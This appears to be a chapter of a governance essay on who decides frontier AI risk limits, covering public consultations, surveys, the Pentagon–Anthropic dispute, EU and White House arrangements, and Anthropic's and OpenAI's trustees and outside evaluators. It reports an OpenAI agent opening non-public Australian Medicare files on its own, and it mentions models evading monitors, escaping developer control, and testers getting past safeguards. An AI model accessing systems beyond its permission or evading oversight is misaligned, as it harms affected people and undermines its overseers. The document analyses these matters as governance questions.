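Four of the five exercises were mainly about how a model should behave. A person can help decide whether a chatbot should take sides in a political argument without influencing whether the company may release a model that could help someone make a weapon. Rules on behaviour go into a constitution or the Model Spec, while limits on catastrophic risk go into a safety policy.

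In a risk prioritisation exercise, the Collective Intelligence Project asked people to complete a sentence about what they wanted to ensure to keep AI safe. Participants compared statements in pairs, and statements chosen more often scored higher. The highest-ranked statement was about making sure that people fully understand AI and do not rely too much on something they don't understand. The second called for sufficient regulation, and the lowest-ranked of the 136 called for removing regulations. On average, statements about oversight and governance ranked above those about any particular danger.

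OpenAI agreed beforehand to consider the results and respond to them, so it owed participants an answer in the sense used earlier for the hospital association. It also met six of them. But the organisers asked only which dangers to measure and reduce, not how much danger a company may accept in exchange for a useful product. They wrote 92 of the 136 statements and removed statements they could not act on, such as one saying that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". The moderators reasonably wanted results that a developer could use, but their rule also excluded the most basic objection a participant could make.

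OpenAI's procedure for the Model Spec has a similar limit, in that the public had the least influence over the strictest rules. Some rules in the Model Spec override others, and OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt public proposals to change higher-ranking rules, especially those at the top level, which users and business customers cannot override.

None of the five exercises asked participants to set a capability threshold, decide on a pause or approve a release. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written policies and gave almost every company 0% for seeking public input or other outside guidance on how much risk to accept. Google DeepMind got 10% for drawing on research and information from industry forums, not for consulting the public. The scores cover what companies had promised in writing by late 2025, so a company may have consulted people without promising to.

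Researchers have started to treat the gap as a problem to solve. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists affected members of the public among those who should help work out how to define acceptable risk in terms of actual harm. It lists developers and several kinds of researcher, but not the public, for the related problem of how to make trade-offs when deciding whether to deploy a model. This division resembles the British approach to nuclear risk, in which people could comment on the limits while specialists applied them to particular reactors.

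### Opinion surveys

Surveys reach people who would not volunteer for a discussion about AI, and several have asked specifically about safety. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American research group, surveyed 3,128 American adults. They asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. Of the respondents, 80% chose keeping the rules and 9% chose developing AI as quickly as possible.

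The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in the United Kingdom in late 2024. Of these, 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to have the power to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults about AI more capable than humans. It reported that 64% thought nobody should develop such systems, either ever or until they are proven safe and controllable.

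The Gallup question is the most informative of these because it includes a tradeoff. When a question omits what they would lose, people readily agree that a regulator should be able to stop a harmful product. The Future of Life Institute's total combines people who want proof of safety first with people who want a permanent ban, and it doesn't define what would count as proof.

These surveys are good evidence that Americans and Britons want safety rules and someone outside the companies to enforce them, but they offer little support for any particular threshold, since a respondent who wants safety rules could accept either limit in the pandemic example. All three predate the Hugging Face attack and the pauses of 2026, which may have changed opinions.

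### Representative samples and authority

A sample is representative if it resembles the population it comes from. A survey of 1,000 people chosen at random usually comes within about three percentage points of the result from asking everyone. The developers' samples were less reliable, because people joined through survey companies and organisers excluded some of them. Their populations were also too narrow for a worldwide risk, since an American sample cannot show what Kenyans think, even if it matches the census well.

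A group can resemble the public without having authority, which is the right to have other people respect its decisions. A perfectly representative sample has no authority if the company writes the question and may ignore the answer. A town council that few people voted for may represent its town badly, but its decisions are still legally binding.

In 2004, the Canadian province of British Columbia chose 160 citizens, almost all by lottery, to study its voting system for most of a year. The government gave them some authority by promising beforehand to hold a referendum on any new system they recommended, so it could not quietly drop their proposal. In 2005, nearly 58% of voters supported the recommendation, short of the 60% the government had required, and the old system stayed.

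A developer could make a similar promise. It could ask an independent organisation to recruit a panel from many countries, present the panel with several possible limits on catastrophic risk and the likely drawbacks of each, and commit to adopting the panel's choice or publishing its reasons for refusing. The public would then have a right to an answer, but only as long as the company kept its promise. A law or a contract with an outside body would make the promise harder to withdraw.

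The political philosopher Cristina Lafont has objected that even a well-designed panel should not decide for everyone else. She argues that the public did not choose the panel's members, who no longer think like the rest of the public after months of study. To follow the panel's decision, people would have to defer to strangers without knowing their reasons. Her objection is strong against a panel with the final word on a threshold, but much weaker against one that publishes a recommendation the company must respond to. It also applies to the present arrangement, in which the public defers to executives it did not choose.

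## Governments

Unlike the executives who set risk thresholds, a democratic government is chosen by citizens, who can vote it out if it fails them. It can also make laws that bind a developer, and it can hire experts to examine secret evidence. It therefore seems a natural choice to speak for hospital patients and other outsiders. But governments also buy AI models and compete with other countries to lead in the technology, so what they want from a developer may differ from what their citizens need.

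### Four roles

A government can deal with an AI developer in four roles:

- As a lawmaker, it sets rules that the developer has to follow.
- As a tester, it examines a model for dangerous capabilities.
- As a customer, it buys the model for its own use, including military use.
- As a representative of the public, it speaks for people whom the developer's decisions affect.

Stakeholder theory doesn't fit governments well when they make laws. Freeman and Reed counted key government agencies among a company's stakeholders, and many versions of the theory tell managers to balance stakeholders' interests against each other. But if a statute requires a safety test, a manager who weighs that requirement against investors' wish for an early release has misunderstood the statute, because the legislature has already weighed those interests. Laws also determine which other stakeholders have claims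 they can enforce, as when California gave employees protection against retaliation.

The other roles fit the theory better. An agency that buys chatbot subscriptions is a customer, and a developer may bargain with it or turn it down. A developer may also weigh an official's request against other interests if no law supports the request. But one government holds all four roles at once. An official who asks a developer to drop a restriction may be asking only as a customer, but the same government can also investigate the company.

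A government represents its citizens, so it should put their interests ahead of its own ambitions, though they may doubt that it does. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* cites polling in which nearly two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would probably not make sure people use AI appropriately. The poll measures confidence, so it doesn't show what respondents want the government to do instead.

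### Testing before release

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a small division of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. Britain's counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, also tests models by agreement with developers. That autumn the two institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers got past its built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly known methods. The institutes published this finding about four weeks after Anthropic released the model, and noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other systems.

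An executive order of June 2026 asks AI developers to give the US government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, but they can decline. The White House finished the testing framework by early August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the framework covers models' ability to hack. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it.

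The framework was still unpublished on 10 September. CBS News reported that neither the government nor the companies have to release test results or say whether a company took part. Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra, and he called the process "productive". Outsiders cannot check that description without knowing what the testers looked for or found.

Suppose government testers discover during those 30 days that a model can break into hospital networks. They can tell the developer, which may fix the problem or delay the release. Officials can also warn hospitals, repair the government's own systems and decline to buy the model. But the scheme is voluntary, so the developer could release the model anyway. Informal pressure may still be strong, because few companies want to ignore a warning from a government that awards contracts and opens investigations.

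The European Union has stronger powers than the United States, where a bad evaluation result leads to a discussion with the developer. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

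Even a well-run American test would come too late for testers to influence the developer's safety policy. Thirty days before release, the developer has already chosen its thresholds and trained the model, though testers can still influence the safeguards and the release date.

The institute's condition makes its influence less certain. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the division, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said that the centre's officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others think the connection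 could bring the centre more attention and money. Publishing the results would help to show who is right, because softened findings are easier to spot if the centre normally publishes. The government does this with cars, sharing crash-test data and setting national standards.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms already allowed the military to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits,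 which existed only in the contract.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential. (Anthropic's revised safety policy took effect on the same day, but that policy covers training and release, whereas this dispute was about contract terms.)

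Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. A day later Emil Michael, the official who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

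Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It gave more weight to the military's need for AI during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses.

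The courts' later rulings also conflict. The table draws on the California order and, for the appeals court, on National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the statute covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Whether a bad motive is necessary | Yes, and the Pentagon had not shown one | No |
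| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Whether Anthropic was entitled to a hearing first | Yes | No, a later one was enough |
| Result | Struck down the designation and the wider bans | Upheld the designation by two votes to one |

One designation fell and the other survived because the statutes are worded differently, but the courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Judge Lin relied on officials' statements, such as Hegseth's accusation of "arrogance". The appeals court pointed out that the Pentagon had continued to do business with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy for AI safety, and had acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term.

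On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider its September ruling. Morse predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Until a court decides otherwise, the Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

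### Who should decide on military use

Trump and Hegseth both appealed to democracy. Their argument, set out in steps, is:

1. People who answer to the voters should decide how a country uses military force.
2. Voters elect the president and Congress, and they do not elect a supplier's executives.
3. A supplier that forbids a lawful military use takes part of that decision for itself.
4. Therefore a supplier should not forbid lawful military uses.

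The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage, because commanders cannot safely base plans on a tool that may refuse a task.

Anthropic's argument starts from the supplier's side:

1. A company may decline to sell its product for a use that it believes is unsafe or wrong.
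2. Anthropic believes that Claude is too unreliable for lethal autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance.
3. If Anthropic declines, the military can still buy from someone else.
4. Therefore Anthropic may decline.

Both arguments depend on whether a refusal takes a decision away from the government. In 2026 it mostly did not. Hegseth himself said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, OpenAI reached an agreement with it within days, and Amodei had offered to help the military move off Claude. The government's argument would be much stronger if one company had the only capable model, or if all the capable developers refused together, because a few executives could then settle a question of national policy.

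Michael also claimed that Anthropic had wanted more than general limits. He said its leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. It is fair to object to a general having to wait for a company's permission in the middle of an operation. But Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond the usage limits, and described the call as a way for the company to allow exceptions. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports Amodei's position that the limits concern broad areas of use and leave operational decisions to the military.

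One can accept both that officials should decide on military use and that a supplier may refuse to sell to them. On that view, the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, as Judge Lin agreed it was free to do, but it would need a further argument to stop a contractor from using Claude for non-military work.

The appeals court's reasoning may matter for safety policies even though the dispute was about contract terms. The majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude under the statute by training it not to perform certain tasks. That description also fits the refusals developers train into their models to guard against cyberattacks and biological weapons. National Law Review warns that the ruling could reach ordinary commercial features. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, feared that it would let the government punish any contractor for lawful restrictions the government disliked.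 Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures against it could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models but leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing and following the code, or they can refuse to sign and show compliance in some other way.

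Far more people took part in drafting the code than in writing any company's safety policy. Thirteen independent experts led the work between September 2024 and July 2025, with input from more than 1,000 participants, including developers, smaller companies, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Participants joined early and could comment on three published drafts before the final version, but the experts did not have to respond to each participant, and the Commission had the final say.

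Developers had better access than other participants. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, reported in April 2025 that developers had attended special workshops with the experts in charge. Civil society groups mostly had to rely on written comments and large online meetings where participants voted on which questions to ask. Some changes to the text also suited developers. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the main risks for them to assess, and the third made assessing it optional. The code would affect American companies most, and the American government also pressed the EU to drop it.

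The sequence of drafts cannot show who caused a change, since the experts may have decided on their own that discrimination belonged elsewhere in the law. Developers also accepted requirements they might have preferred to avoid. The final code generally requires independent outside evaluators to assess the most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. Meta refused to sign, complaining that the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

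A thousand participants helped write the code's procedure for deciding what level of risk is acceptable, which is the most important question. Under the code, each developer writes a safety framework and sets that level itself, and the Commission can challenge the result. This is close to the companies' own practice.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement under which companies monitor their models during training and use, and set up an internal team to check that these controls work. The companies also promise to hire an outside auditor and to have an independent board committee review their compliance.

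Officials and the companies set dates for these steps at a meeting on 3 December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to have the internal team and auditor in place by 31 December 2026, and will aim for the board committees to meet by 31 January 2027. Nobody can sue a company that misses these dates. Trump accurately called the approach "self-policing", since the company runs the controls, hires the auditor and reviews the result.

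The public's role comes afterwards, through the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump created in October. They are to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies before reporting on the technology's risks and opportunities. Their report is due after 120 days, in early February, when the companies should already have their auditors and minimum standards in place.

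### What the developers ask for

Developers disagree about how much power a government should have over a release. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the public positions of five developers. Microsoft's position comes from a 2023 paper and may be out of date.

| Company | Government power over a release | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An agency that could test models and block a release that posed a significant risk of catastrophe | Independent assessors, with safeguards such as random assignment |
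| OpenAI | A stronger federal testing centre, with no stated view on whether it could stop a release | Independent audits, along with public safety frameworks and incident reports |
| Google | Developers would certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision | Annual audits, at first of whether a company followed its own process |
| Microsoft (2023) | A new regulator that would license models and the data centres that train them | Testing as part of licensing |
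| Meta | No review before release, but early access to partly trained models for the government | No proposal for external audits |

Anthropic has made the most detailed proposal, a draft bill it sent to members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the bill builds on a framework for developers of very large models. The framework covers developers if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly research spending exceeds $1 billion. These developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and reports, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Registered outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and tell the department about any imminent danger within 72 hours.

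The draft allows the government to block a model only if the model poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order. A model likely to help criminals shut down one hospital might fall below both limits, in which case the government could not use this power to block it.

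Under the bill, other federal agencies could not suspend a model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that clause because several agencies stopped doing business with it within a week, though the clause would not require any agency to buy a model. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. This is consistent with Anthropic's stated position that federal law should replace state law only if it is at least as strong, but states would lose some freedom to add stricter rules later.

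### Whether companies are writing their own rules

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. A rule that costs $50 million a year to follow would be a minor burden for OpenAI but could put a new company out of business. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, raised a similar concern in September when developers discussed coordinating on safety. He thought they were asking for barriers to entry and said, "That sure sounds like moat digging," NDTV Profit reported.

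His suspicion fits some proposals better than others. Licensing every powerful model could well protect established companies. But Anthropic's draft would exempt smaller developers, so a new competitor would face the costs of complying only after it had grown large.

Developers can also reply that lawmakers need their knowledge and remain free to reject their drafts. Officials who have never trained a model may write a rule that is easy to evade or impossible to follow. The five companies' proposals contradict each other, which gives legislators a choice. Some ideas in Congress did not come from developers. Senator Bernie Sanders, for instance, announced a bill to ban AI that could exceed human control. OpenAI has backed two bipartisan efforts led by members of Congress, and its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said it would support "Whatever we can get through".

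This reply works only if lawmakers make a comparable effort to hear from other people. A company can influence a law by deciding what the first draft leaves out. Legislators may then spend months debating whether the limit should be 50 deaths or 20 without asking why the draft covers only three kinds of danger. Pielemeier and colleagues want inclusive governance that clearly assigns responsibility and liability. A legislature could move towards this by paying for independent technical advice, publishing the drafts it receives from companies, and explaining which outside objections it accepted. The EU's process met part of that standard. Anthropic shared its bill privately, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* reports that the company would not say how widely.

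### Australia and the Medicare files

All of these American arrangements are between developers and their home government. The Seoul commitments also single out home governments as trusted actors. A 2026 case bears on whether involving the home government is enough.

In June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, at least ten weeks later. How much of that delay was OpenAI's fault depends on when the company found out. Either way, until officials knew, they could not check what the agent had seen, close the gap it had used or warn anyone whose information was at risk.

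Australia had a stake because it owned the portal and is responsible for protecting its citizens' health records. It was a stakeholder under Freeman's broad definition and an involuntary one under Clarkson's. Under the all-affected principle, it should have had a say in how much freedom OpenAI's agents had on the internet.

Australia had almost no standing before the event, because OpenAI's safety policy does not entitle a foreign government to comment on a test, see its results or object to it. Afterwards, Australia could use its own law, which makes unauthorised access to restricted data a crime. But a prosecutor has to prove intent, and it is unclear whose intent counts when an agent does something that nobody told it to do. Australia could also demand an explanation. OpenAI would have good commercial reasons to provide one, but a right to an explanation would be more reliable than OpenAI's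 goodwill.

The home-government rule has practical advantages. A developer deals with one set of officials, shares secrets with fewer people and knows whose instructions to follow. The US government can also pass a warning to its allies. But it answers to American voters and has little reason to slow a leading American company for the sake of Australian patients. The rule protects Australians only if the US government knows about the danger and chooses to act on it.

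International law offers a partial precedent for holding a government responsible for harm that its companies cause abroad. In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in Canada, damaged farms across the border in Washington State. The United States took up the farmers' case with Canada, and an international tribunal ordered Canada to pay compensation and make the smelter control its emissions. However, the case took more than a decade, and states still disagree about how far this responsibility extends to harm that private companies cause through computer networks.

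Australia could instead make its own rules, as the EU did when it required developers to report serious incidents. It has less leverage than the EU because its market is smaller and a developer could more easily afford to leave. In 2021, when Australia was preparing to make technology companies pay for news, Facebook blocked news for Australian users for about a week, and the government amended its bill. But Facebook then restored the news and made deals with publishers. Australia has more power than the small country in the salience table.

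Current American proposals would not have solved the Australian government's problem. Anthropic's draft bill would send incident reports to the Commerce Department. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in October three US agencies issued voluntary practices for incidents in AI training and testing, including notifying government and confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work. Developers could ignore these practices, and a foreign government could not enforce them.

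A right narrower than a veto would have met most of Australia's needs. A developer that discovered its agents had entered a government's systems would have to notify that government within a fixed time, hand over the relevant logs, and explain in writing what it had changed before running similar agents again. Australia still could not have prevented the first intrusion, but its officials could have begun protecting patients as soon as OpenAI knew about it. Giving every affected country a veto would go too far, because a model on the internet can affect nearly every country, and any one of them could then stop a release.

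## Trustees and outside evaluators who act for others

A hospital patient in Australia cannot read an AI developer's confidential test results or vote at its board meetings, so someone else has to look after the patient's interests inside the company, if anyone does. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the people best placed to do this are trustees, the directors of a nonprofit, and outside researchers who study the company's models, none of whom the patient chose.

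### Trustees, delegates and evaluators

A delegate carries instructions. If the members of a hospital association vote to oppose a release and send someone to tell the developer, that person has no authority to accept a compromise. A trustee uses their own judgement about what is good for the people they represent. In 1774, Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that their member of Parliament owed them his judgement even where it differed from their opinion. An evaluator finds out facts, such as how often a model evades its monitors, and reports them to the people who decide what to do.

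The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI do not include delegates. Nobody could collect instructions from everyone a model might harm, and people cannot give useful instructions about a test result they are not allowed to see. A trustee can look at the secret evidence and respond to it. Burke's voters could withdraw their support if they disliked his judgement, and by 1780 he had so little left in Bristol that he gave up the contest there. The Australian patient has no similar remedy against a trustee.

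In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished acting in people's interests from having their authority and from answering to them afterwards. A doctor who treats an unconscious patient acts in the patient's interests without instructions. The same reasoning is a fair defence of trustees who act for future people or for billions of strangers. It is weaker when the people at risk can speak for themselves, because a good doctor consults the patient once they wake up. A trustee who could consult hospital associations about a cyberattack threshold therefore needs a reason for not consulting them.

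The people whom trustees and outside evaluators represent cannot remove them, so it matters more who can. Their independence depends on who appoints them, pays them, controls what information they receive and can dismiss them. If the developer has all four powers, the public has to rely on the character and reputation of the trustees and evaluators.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023. It is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so it has no named beneficiaries and instead serves a stated purpose, which is the same as Anthropic's own: the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue a trustee who wastes its money, but no one can sue Anthropic's trustees as a beneficiary. John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, lawyers who described the design in October 2023, wrote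 that the company and shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough can enforce the trust agreement.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a long search for people with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. This prevents Anthropic's executives and investors from choosing trustees, but it also lets like-minded trustees keep choosing people who agree with them. No seat is reserved for a hospital association, a trade union or a foreign country.

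The Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. Under the 2023 plan, it would elect more directors as time passed and Anthropic raised money, reaching a majority of the board within four years. Its early choices were Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Once elected, these directors have the same legal duties as the others and do not take orders from the Trust. The trustees therefore influence most releases only through their choice of directors.

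Anthropic expected to make most changes to the Trust with the trustees' agreement, but a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust and its powers without it. The required supermajority rises as the Trust gains seats, although the 2023 announcement gave no figures. Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher who follows developers' commitments, argued in 2024 that the Trust might therefore be powerless. He thought outsiders could not tell without reading the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

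How serious the problem is depends on the percentage of votes required and on who holds the votes. If the rule required 80%, shareholders with just over 20% of the votes could block changes to the Trust. Founders and employees who believe in the arrangement might hold that much. But once Anthropic lists its shares on a stock exchange, they may sell to people who have never thought about it.

A large enough group of shareholders can abolish the Trust's powers, which Anthropic defended as a failsafe for an experimental design. Some failsafe is sensible, because the trustees elect each other and nobody else could replace them if they became foolish or corrupt. But giving this power to shareholders is a weakness, because the Trust exists partly so that investors' interests do not always win.

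### The Trust's role in the safety policy

Anthropic gave the Trust a more direct part in safety decisions in April 2026, in version 3.2 of its safety policy. Under the July version, the Trust has powers of very different strength:

- It receives the Risk Reports and regular briefings on training, test results and safeguards.
- It can require an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, although Anthropic may keep that review private.
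- It must approve the outside reviewers Anthropic selects, while the board is only consulted.
- It can block a decision that rests largely on the argument that competitors' models are already dangerous.
- It gives advice on amendments to the policy, which the board then approves or rejects.

The Trust only advises on amendments to the policy, so the board could repeal any other power the policy gives the Trust. For example, after consulting the trustees, the board could repeal the Trust's right to request reviews, just as it dropped the pledge to pause. The Trust's power to elect directors is more secure because it comes with the Trust's shares. Trustees could use that power to defend the Trust's powers under the policy by removing directors who voted for repeal, but only directors they had elected.

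### When outside review is compulsory

Unless the Trust requests it, Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a model beyond the automated-research threshold. The Trust can decide on its own that the redactions are too heavy, but the company decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

People disagreed about this in autumn 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a stronger view from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. If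 Anthropic disagrees, its own interpretation determines whether the review is compulsory. The Trust's right to ask for a review is most valuable in a dispute like this, because it does not depend on the threshold.

Anthropic sought reviews before the dispute ended. According to METR's *Updates*, METR published its reviews of two sections of the August Risk Report on 20 October and 5 November. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons.

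Under the policy, these reviews come too late to prevent a bad decision. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report and any plans that depend on it. Anthropic says it will try to work towards finishing the outside review before the board and the Trust see the report. Trustees could then read independent criticism before deciding whether to object.

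The rules on who may review are stricter. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. Anthropic also rules out teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on AI developers continuing to work with them. Reviewers see almost the whole report, since Anthropic may withhold only what it legally has to. They can publicly criticise the redactions and Anthropic's conduct during the review, as long as they do not reveal confidential information.

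METR passes the financial test. METR's *Featured Research* states that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and credits for using them. METR still depends on developers for information and would have much less to report if they stopped cooperating.

A review also begins from the developer's own argument. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for the February report and shared a draft of its internal review. This helped METR find weak steps in Anthropic's argument. But an outsider who starts from the developer's list of dangers may miss dangers the developer never considered. To find them, an evaluator would have to investigate inside the company and build a separate argument.

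### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints OpenAI's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee are OpenAI's nearest equivalent to Anthropic's Trust. Their members are trustees in Burke's sense because they use their own judgement to serve a mission that covers everyone. The table compares the committee with the Trust.

| Question | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI's safety committee |
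|---|---|---|
| Who appoints its members? | The existing trustees | The Foundation's board, which chooses its own successors |
| Does it gain when the company does? | No, trustees have no share in the profits | Indirectly, because the Foundation owns a large stake |
| Who informs it? | Anthropic's management, and any reviewers it approves | OpenAI's management, and the company's board meetings, which its chair may attend |
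| Who can dismiss its members? | The other trustees, by not re-electing them | The Foundation's board |
| Can it stop a release? | Only if the argument about competitors plays a major role | Yes |

OpenAI's committee has the stronger formal power over releases, but the Trust is more separate from the company's business. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation, a delay that cut the company's value by 1% would have cost the Foundation about $1.3 billion. The Foundation would have spent that money on charitable work, so its conflict of interest is more respectable than a private investor's, but its directors still have a reason to hope that a model is safe. OpenAI can reply that its restructuring terms forbid the company's directors from considering shareholders' financial interests on safety matters.

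The overlap between the two boards helps the Foundation's directors learn what the company is doing, which is hard for part-time trustees. It also means that when the Foundation reviews a decision by the company's board, most of the people reviewing it helped make it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board but can observe the company's meetings, so he is informed about its decisions without having made them. Extending his arrangement to the rest of the committee would answer much of the criticism of the overlap.

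### The September pledges

Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, proposed that developers admit outside evaluators to work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would also admit evaluators and give them "employee-like access".

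OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's support for independent tests of unreleased models to the launch of GPT-4. A tester who receives a model learns only how it responds to the tester's questions, while an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor who works inside the developer) may also see how the developer trains the model, what its monitors have flagged and what its staff worry about.

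According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed their "editorial independence" days later. Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies were seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

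The negotiators also discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Either measure would protect secrets but reduce the evaluators' independence. Staff may tell evaluators less with a colleague in the room, and an evaluator who can work for only one developer at a time has more to lose by offending it.

Evaluators had issued minimum conditions in September. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for evaluators to control their findings, get broad access and be protected from retaliation. On 14 October, METR also proposed private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about any limits on access.

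### What Anthropic has done

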